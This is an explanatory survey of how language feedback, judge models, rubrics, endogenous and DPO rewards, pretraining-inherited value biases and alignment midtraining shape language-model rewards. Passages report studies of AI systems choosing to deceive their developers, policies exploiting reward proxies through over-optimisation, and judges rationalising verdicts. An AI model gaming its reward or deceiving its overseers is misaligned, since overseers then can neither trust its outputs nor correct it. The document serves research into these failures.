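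Interest in written feedback revived in 2025, when reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had become standard. This training usually scores each answer only as right or wrong, which doesn't show where a long solution failed. *More Than a Score* (2026) distinguishes methods that use criticism only to revise the current answer from those that use it to change the model's weights. The second kind is harder because the model must later do well without criticism.

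Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. The model writes a program, the computer returns an error message, and the model then rereads its program with the message in view. Each token gets the score

log( P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | question, earlier tokens) ).

In one example, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers up to n, and the feedback is that the function should leave out n itself. If the feedback lowers the probability of the token that includes n from 0.8 to 0.2, that token scores log 0.25, or −1.39, and training makes it less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect score about zero. Ordinary training would have penalised every token in the program equally.

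With an 8-billion-weight model, this method solved 48.8% of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for training on pass-or-fail rewards, and it reached 41.2% with a quarter as many attempts. Error messages weren't the only source of the gain. In a shorter run, error messages alone gave 39.9%, the model's own correct solutions to the same problem gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. The advantage also grew with model size, and a 1.5-billion-weight model did worse with this method than with pass-or-fail rewards, as one would expect if the method depends on the model understanding the message.

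In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large model criticise a small model's answers. They tried two ways of training the small model to answer better even without a critique. In self-distillation, the small model revises its answer after reading the critique, then learns to give good revisions on its first attempt. In feedback modelling, it learns to predict the critique, which is next-token prediction on a new kind of text. The table shows results on first attempts, without any critique. Writing scores are out of 10.

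| Test | Reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the critique mattered. But the critic had 235 billion weights and the learner 8 billion, so some of the gain may be knowledge transferred from a stronger model. The experiments don't show how well the method would work with critiques from people.

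*Critique-GRPO* (2025) also combines critiques with numerical rewards, and considers critiques that range from a bare verdict to a step-by-step assessment. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a policy without numerical rewards to write answers that fit given feedback, much as an image generator produces images that fit a caption. This method explicitly relies on the model's existing understanding of the feedback. In 2018, Rohin Shah doubted that turning language into a reward function would be of much use once agents could understand language, and these methods make his doubt look more reasonable.

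### Judges that write, and rubrics

Most reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward, and a generative reward model gets one from a written judgment. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given a question and some answers, the model writes the principles that matter for that question, assesses each answer against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. A program then extracts the scores from the text.

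Because the model writes something different each time, it can judge the same answers repeatedly and add up the scores. If answer A gets 7, 6 and 8 and answer B gets 7, 8 and 8, B wins by 23 to 21, although the two tied in the first and third judgments. A conventional reward model returns the same number every time, so running it again adds no information. Liu and colleagues also train a separate reward model to identify bad judgments, and they shuffle the answers each time because judges can be biased towards a position in the list.

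Writing out reasons doesn't automatically improve a judgment. When the DeepSeek-GRM team tested earlier methods, a language model prompted to act as a judge averaged 67.8 across four test sets, and a conventional reward model averaged 68.6. On questions with checkable answers, the judge scored 58.8 and the reward model 66.7. DeepSeek-GRM is therefore trained further, with a reward of +1 when it gives its highest score to the answer known to be best and −1 otherwise. This training still requires preference data. The team found that the trained model beat existing methods overall, and that sampling more judgments from it helped more than switching to a larger model.

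Choosing good principles seems harder than applying them. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It rose to 77.8% when the team kept only principles that had led to correct scores. For Gemma-2-27B, the model from which DeepSeek-GRM started, the figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. The last figure for each model is inflated because the team used the right answers to select the principles.

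An expert or a stronger model makes this choice when writing a rubric. The rubric lists criteria for one question and assigns points to each, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and third, its reward is 7/10, or 0.7. Rubrics suit questions such as requests for medical advice, where a program can't check the whole answer but a reader can check whether it mentions a dangerous drug interaction. The judge needs to understand only the criterion and the answer. Sparrow's results support using specific criteria, since raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general. But a rubric can dilute the effect of a serious fault, as Sparrow's scoring formula does, unless that fault carries a heavy penalty.

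Rubrics can also encourage padding, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. Judges that score an answer as a whole may favour length too, and so do people. When Scheurer and colleagues had a language model pick the best of five revised summaries, human raters preferred its choice to a random one 56% of the time. They preferred the longest summary to a random one 65% of the time. A judge that learns from human preferences will probably learn to favour length.

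Language models may also favour text like their own. In the same experiments, machine-written revisions were much easier for GPT-3 to predict than human summaries, and it learned more from them even though the human summaries were generally better. If a judge gives predictable text higher scores than its quality merits, a policy can raise its score by imitating the judge's style. This bias could affect the writing scores in the table above, because language models both wrote the critiques and marked the results.

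### The agenda's three predictions

Leike and colleagues predicted that language would make feedback more efficient, improve generalisation and make reward models easier to interpret. The prediction about efficiency has held up best. They expected a system to translate people's remarks into the format of the reward model's training data. Constitutional AI does this with principles instead, and turned 16 of them into more than 180,000 comparisons. The evidence for using remarks about individual answers is weaker. In the one experiment that collected both critiques and comparisons from the same people, the critiques weren't clearly more useful. Newer results with textual feedback are much stronger, but that feedback came from computers rather than people.

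There is encouraging but loosely measured evidence that InstructGPT generalised beyond its training. It followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code with very little training on either, though it often replied in English and the team didn't count how often it succeeded. Its reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose judgements weren't in their training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were.

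The agenda also suggested that language might make generalisation more predictable to humans. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions so generally that it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic, which is predictable enough in hindsight. It was harder to foresee that rewarding humility would teach the model to hedge about whether a cannonball would damage a pumpkin.

Written principles are easier to inspect than labels, because a person can read 16 principles but can't take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. It is less clear that written reasoning shows how a model reaches its judgment. Bai and colleagues found that their model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were usually less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing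 an answer, its probabilities became so extreme that the team had to limit them to between 40% and 60%.

Liu and colleagues found a problem similar to the rationalisations the agenda had warned about. When they told their judge which answer was best and asked for an assessment, it sometimes took a shortcut to the verdict, especially on reasoning problems. They trained it further on whether its scores picked out the best answer, which checks the verdict but not the reasons given for it.

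## Rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities

In 2018, Leike and colleagues wrote that most existing prose can't serve directly as reward labels because it lacks annotations. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the annotations are unnecessary because any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function that one can calculate from the model's outputs without further training. They call this function the endogenous reward and suggest that it could make separate reward models obsolete.

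The argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Here the behaviour is writing. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is the text with that token added.

### From next-token scores to a reward

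A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with softmax:

p(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)).

The letter Q comes from reinforcement learning, where Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Li and colleagues treat the logits as these action values. The value of a whole state is then

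V(s) = log Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)),

which is close to the largest logit when one token dominates. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log p(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Since Q(s, a) covers all reward from this token onwards and V(s′) covers all reward after it, the difference is the reward for the token itself:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = log p(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Treating logits as action values is justified if we assume that an expert wrote the text, picking each token with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of choosing token a after text s. Better tokens are then more common, but others still occur. Under this assumption, the Q that best explains a body of text is the one that makes the text most probable, and next-token prediction finds that Q.

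Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had already shown in *From r to Q* (2024) that every language model is optimal for some reward function. This is true even of a network with random weights, since it also has logits. The existence of such a reward therefore doesn't show that the reward is good. Training on text only makes the reward fit that text.

### A two-token answer

Suppose a model answers "How was the film?" in two tokens. For the first token, "very" has a logit of 2 and "quite" a logit of 1. After "very", "good" has a logit of 3 and "bad" a logit of 1. The answer then ends, so the final V is zero.

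| Token | Logit | Log-probability | V before | V after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | 2 | −0.31 | 2.31 | 3.13 | −1.13 |
| good | 3 | −0.13 | 3.13 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Total | | −0.44 | | | 1.87 |

The middle V is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. The total is therefore the log-probability of the whole answer plus the starting V, which is −0.44 + 2.31 = 1.87. The starting V depends only on the question, so it doesn't affect comparisons between two answers to the same question. The total for "Very bad" is −0.13, which is 2 lower. That gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities (64% and 9%).

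The rewards for individual tokens mean less than their total. Adding 5 to both logits after "very" wouldn't change any probability, but the reward for "very" would fall to −6.13 and the reward for "good" would rise to 8. Next-token prediction gives no reason to prefer either version. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller method as next-token prediction plus a term that regularises the difference between successive values. Li and colleagues prove their equivalence for the version without this term.

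### Likelihood or quality?

Ranking answers by their total endogenous reward is therefore the same as ranking them by probability. This favours common answers over rare ones, and short answers over long ones. If every token has a probability of 50%, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −69 and a 200-token answer has −139, so the shorter answer ranks higher even if the longer one is better.

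Li and colleagues acknowledge the connection and describe their reward as a shaped version of log-probability, meaning that the V terms affect when the reward arrives but not which policy is best. They also say that responses common in the training data will tend to get higher rewards.

They treat this as quality mainly because of a theorem. If the text comes from an expert who writes nearly optimally for the true reward, and the model closely matches the expert's probabilities, then the model's reward will rank answers much as the true reward would. The probabilities of preferring one answer to another under the two rewards differ by at most αHε/2, where α is a temperature (1 in the example above), H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. For an answer of 500 tokens with α = 1, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004,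 because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A language model is unlikely to be that accurate for every token in every context.

They also point out that some existing judges are special cases of their formula. If a prompt contains a question, an answer and the words "Is the answer correct?", the log-probability of "Yes" is a sensible reward because "Yes" is a verdict on the answer. Their own method scores the answer by its probability, and a probable answer may be incorrect.

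A more convincing reply is that the probability of an answer depends on the instructions before it. On a dataset with different preferences for four fields, choosing answers by this reward gave the preferred academic answer 76.9% of the time with an academic prompt, but only 30.4% with an entertainment prompt. This provides the conditional reward that the 2018 agenda proposed, and it requires no reward training. But it works only if the model follows instructions, which plain GPT-3 didn't do reliably.

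Stiennon and colleagues' results on summaries in 2020 are also evidence against using likelihood as a measure of quality.

### Are writers experts?

Under the assumption about experts, a more common statement counts as a preferred one. If 60% of writers repeat a misconception and 40% correct it, the misconception's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to explain why pretraining isn't enough. A model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers to questions about it.

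Leike and colleagues raised two objections to inverse reinforcement learning in section 7.2 of the 2018 agenda. The first is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because then no action is better than any other. The assumption about experts rules out this solution, since an expert with no preferences would use every token equally often. But Li and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't reveal the true reward, which is why their theorem covers only comparisons between answers.

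Even those comparisons depend on how people's writing relates to their aims. A mistaken writer who wants to inform and a writer who wants to mislead can produce the same sentence. The agenda cites a result that inverse reinforcement learning is impossible without assumptions about human rationality. Assuming that writers are near-optimal makes the problem solvable, but that assumption poorly describes the people who write on the web.

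The other objection is that acting is often an inefficient way to communicate a preference. In the agenda's example, asking for coffee every morning at 8am is much easier than making it oneself at 8am for several days. Text has an advantage here because it contains the request. But the endogenous reward treats the request as an action to imitate rather than as a statement of what the writer wants, so it favours a system that asks for coffee over one that makes it.

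The assumption is much more reasonable for supervised fine-tuning, where people write answers that are meant to be good. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to that stage and calculates each token's reward relative to a baseline. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes a stronger claim about pretraining, that the reward in a model's logits captures the logical consistency of its data. But the derivation doesn't distinguish logic from anything else that makes text predictable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also treats pretraining as imitation, but presents explicit reward models as the way to go beyond it.

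### Tests of the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues tested their endogenous reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. Computed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the best method that prompted the same model to judge the answers. An earlier Skywork reward model, trained on preference data, averaged 70.1%. The endogenous reward did much better than Skywork's model on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but worse on mathematics, code and safety.

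This result is impressive for a method with no reward training, but it doesn't test pretraining alone. Alibaba had already tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a chatbot, partly with preference data, so the model's probabilities reflect judgments that didn't come from ordinary text.

The score used in the experiment also differs from the one in the theory. Li and colleagues gave each token 0.93 times the weight of the one before, until the weight reached a floor of 0.03 at about the fiftieth token. With these weights, the V terms no longer cancel. In the two-token example, the total becomes −1.13 + 0.93 × 3 = 1.66. Adding 5 to both logits after "very" changes the total to 1.31, although the two models would write identical text. The weighting probably helps by reducing the penalty on long answers, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

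In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using a frozen copy of the model to compute the reward. The trained model's average score on five tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Each token had 0.95 times the weight of the previous one, with no minimum weight, so the hundredth token counted only 0.6% as much as the first. The final answer in a long solution would have had almost no direct effect on the reward, and the improvement may have come mostly from tidier solutions. In the one example they print, the original model starts writing Python code and makes up the code's output, while the trained model gives a clear solution. They compared the trained model only with the original, so it is hard to tell how much another simple reward would have raised the score.

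The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows what this kind of training tends to do. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

ρ(y)^(1 + 1/β),

where ρ is the base model and β is the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues used β = 0.01, which makes the exponent 101. Leaving aside their weighting of tokens, if a question has only two possible answers and the base model gives them 51% and 49%, the optimal policy gives them about 98% and 2%.

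Training on the endogenous reward therefore makes the model's most probable answers even more probable. That can help in mathematics if the model's errors are scattered over many wrong answers, but it would make the model repeat common misconceptions more often. Li and colleagues recognise that their method could amplify biases and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or rules. They also prove that the upper bound on the model's error grows more slowly with length after this training, but the proof uses the same assumption about experts, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

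### The log-ratio reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also computes a reward from a language model's probabilities, but it uses human comparisons to change those probabilities first. The reward is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where π is the model being trained and ρ is a frozen copy from before the training. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it in 2023 from the same rearrangement of the optimal-policy formula that POLAR later used. The constant term, β log Z, cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

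P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π(B)/ρ(B))).

DPO adjusts π until this formula fits the comparisons. This produces a finished policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. To predict a 73% preference for A with β = 0.1, the model has to increase the odds of writing A rather than B by a factor of about 22,000, which is about 5% per token over a 200-token answer. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights.

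Dividing by ρ removes any credit an answer gets for being likely before preference training. At the start of that training, π and ρ are identical, so every answer has a reward of log 1, or zero. This reward therefore doesn't rank a pretrained model's answers until someone supplies comparisons, whereas the endogenous reward already ranks them all. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", could easily suggest that the DPO reward also ranks answers before any comparisons are supplied.

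### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model for new answers, but it tends to be less accurate than a conventional one. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*) trained pairs of reward models from the same language models, with the same comparisons and loss. In each pair, the explicit model had an added output layer, like Ziegler and colleagues' reward model, and the implicit model used the log-ratio as its reward.

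One possible explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The 2018 agenda had used the same problem as an example of something easier to check than to solve. On new networks, the implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it produced no correct routes. This is possible because training can make a correct route many times more probable and still leave it very unlikely to be generated.

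A simpler experiment showed that the implicit models' actual weakness was handling paraphrases. The team trained both explicit and implicit models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means they almost always preferred the response that disagreed.

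This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. Training that makes one expression of agreement more likely can therefore make another less likely in the same position, even though both mean the same thing. An explicit reward model avoids the problem because it computes its score from the internal representation, and pretraining has usually given sentences with similar meanings similar representations. In a simplified case with fixed representations and one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can do no better than chance on tokens absent from its training data, while an explicit one can rank them correctly.

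They then trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights on either general chat or mathematics. For chat, the reworded answers were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. For mathematics, they came from a different mathematics test. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar questions | 75.2 | 64.6 |
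| Chat | Reworded answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar questions | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on new wording in both cases, but better when they moved from chat to mathematics and code. The theory explains why explicit models should have no special advantage on a new subject, but not why implicit ones were 10 points ahead, which Razin and colleagues leave open. Explicit models also lost accuracy when chat answers were reworded, so good representations reduce the problem but do not remove it. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that even a small change in wording creates a sequence that was probably not in a reward model's training data.

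These experiments didn't test the endogenous reward, which involves no training on comparisons. However, Razin and colleagues found that removing ρ from the implicit reward, which leaves the log-probability of the answer, didn't close the gap. This log-probability also depends on wording. If "doctor" is ten times as likely as "physician" in some sentence, choosing "doctor" adds 2.3 to the reward without changing the meaning.

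Razin and colleagues also tested reward models that are prompted to say whether an answer is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These behaved like the explicit models, so a language model's probabilities can provide a more robust reward when they are used to judge an answer than when they measure how likely the model is to write it.

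## What reward models inherit from pretraining, and what it leaves unsolved

Ziegler's team started from a pretrained network because their reward model needed to understand language. A network that learns language from ordinary text inevitably also learns what people write about love, success, authority and AI. Some of this affects the reward, even when no rater has expressed an opinion on it.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

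Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, can differ in what they score as good. In 2025, researchers at Oxford had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the size and source of this difference.

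They took ten leading models from RewardBench, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion weights each. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ranked 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use to code values in text. The dictionary's agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while its communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

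Agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models as answers about the best thing, while communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The two families' average ranks were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks follow a bell curve, a value drawn at random from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

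The tilt is moderate, and both families scored communion words highly. The ten highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The reversal is important because a reward model might score a word highly just because it is common, which would raise its rank as an answer to both questions. The same family ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, from a second dictionary, higher for both the best thing and the worst thing, so those differences are harder to interpret as values. Words about care reversed, as agency and communion words had.

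### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, give to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same split, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained.

To look beyond the dictionary, they used the log-ratio from DPO, with one company's model in place of the trained policy and the other's in place of the frozen copy. The raw ratio is misleading for rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model will ever write it. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

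½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The rare token's score drops to about 0.0000035, while a word with probabilities of 10% and 30% scores 0.22. Of the 85,517 tokens ranked for the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first, making it the most characteristic of Llama. "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

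These comparisons trace the difference to pretraining, but they don't show which texts caused it. The two companies' models also differ in design and training method.

### How far more comparisons shrink the gap

Published reward models often differ in their preference data as well as their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same comparisons, with the same loss and settings. The datasets were Skywork's, with about 77,000 comparisons, and subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000.

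On the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first few checkpoints and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, and scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model, but the gap never closed. The amount of data mattered more than the choice of dataset, which made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap, more than OpenAI had used for summaries in 2020.

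Even 100,000 comparisons are probably not always enough to close the gap. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the others remained at the largest quantity tested. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too. Christian and colleagues, however, trained only small matrices added to each network, and training all the weights might have moved the rewards further.

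The persistence makes sense because the Bradley-Terry loss constrains the reward only on the pairs in the data, and a choice between two answers about recipes or code gives little information about freedom and love. Where the comparisons don't determine the score, it depends on features the network already has. This helps a reward model judge subjects its comparisons never covered, but its scores also reflect opinions that no rater expressed.

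Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy against these reward models, and nearly all their tests used one-word answers. But the formula for the optimal policy implies that an inherited bias can affect the policy twice, through the starting probabilities ρ and through the reward r. Suppose a base model writes "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and a reward model built on it scores "Freedom" 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes "Freedom" about 15 times as often as "Love" (2 × e²).

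Some evidence also comes from policies. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models' trade-offs between values change during preference training. The largest shifts came early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

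### Putting preferences into pretraining

If pretraining influences a model's values, developers could try to shape those values by changing pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score every sentence of their training text for offensive language, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence. They trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the marked text with ordinary next-token prediction. When prompted with the "good" marker, the network produced text with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a network pretrained in the usual way. The offensive sentences stayed in the data, so the network could still learn what they were like.

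Introducing the markers only for the last half or tenth of training usually worked less well. In a post about *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the team suggests that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour, but says it lacks strong evidence for this.

The toxicity figures come from the same classifier that supplied the markers, so they partly measure how well the network learned that classifier's criteria for toxicity. The classifier was fine-tuned from RoBERTa, an earlier pretrained model, so even here the feedback depended on a previous round of pretraining.

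Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the content of the text instead. They pretrained networks with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the networks, they added about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to deceive its developers. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The team then gave each network thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one:

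| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse. The fall to 9% is much more convincing. It extended to questions for which the team had generated no documents, although those questions have the same format as the others and cover similar risks.

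All four networks then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the network pretrained on extra documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary one 34%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. The network pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AI also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one, so later training can reverse the effect of pretraining documents.

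Tice and colleagues didn't build reward models on these networks, but they found that changing only the training text changed the networks' choices. A comparison of Llama and Gemma can't isolate the effect of the training text.

### When later training overrides the text

The effect is less reliable in larger models and more realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the same documents. This training took place between pretraining and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code. The multiple-choice questions still showed a difference, though a smaller one.

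In most conversational tests, adding documents about aligned AI had similar effects to adding documents about misaligned AI, and either way the model behaved at least as well as it did with neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three versions of the model didn't differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply make alignment more salient.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later data can override such documents in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about fictional dispatchers who follow a charter even when doing so costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples favoured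 profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

This appears to conflict with Christian and colleagues' finding that a bias can survive tens of thousands of comparisons. The most likely explanation is that the 164 examples were about the choice that the test measured, whereas ordinary preference data rarely concern freedom or love. Pretraining seems to have most influence on questions that later training leaves open. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) further supports this by showing that models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which statement of principles their earlier training documents had discussed.

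### Over-optimisation

A reward model is only an approximation, however good its base model is. If a policy trains against it for long enough, the score can keep rising while the quality that people care about falls. Researchers call this form of reward hacking over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in 2020 in models trained to write summaries. Measuring it takes a lot of labour because someone has to keep judging the policy's output as training goes on.

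In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labelling by using a second reward model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers to score highly on a proxy and tracked the gold score.

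They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. When the proxy picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the first formula below, and under reinforcement learning it followed the second:

R(d) = d(a − b d)

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, the gain has disappeared.

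Part of the problem comes from selecting the answer with the highest proxy score. That answer is probably good, but the proxy probably also overrates it. If quality and error are independent and have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is error. With well-behaved errors, selection would only slow the improvement in quality. The actual decline in quality requires another cause, such as text on which the proxy makes unusually large errors.

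Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, so a larger pretrained network didn't noticeably reduce the minimum number of comparisons needed. Gao and colleagues mention that some of OpenAI's other results contradicted this. The KL penalty, on which Ziegler's team had relied, had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence. Methods such as DPO, which do without a separate reward model, don't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits them.

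### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They assume that the true rewards of all possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that uses M comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy can then raise the average reward by no more than

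σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

The limit from K matches the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues had observed. The limit from M comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about any others. It can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

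The limit grows extremely slowly with the number of comparisons. In the most favourable case, with p = 1, using 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that K, which measures how far the policy moves, should grow in proportion to the logarithm of M, because moving further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

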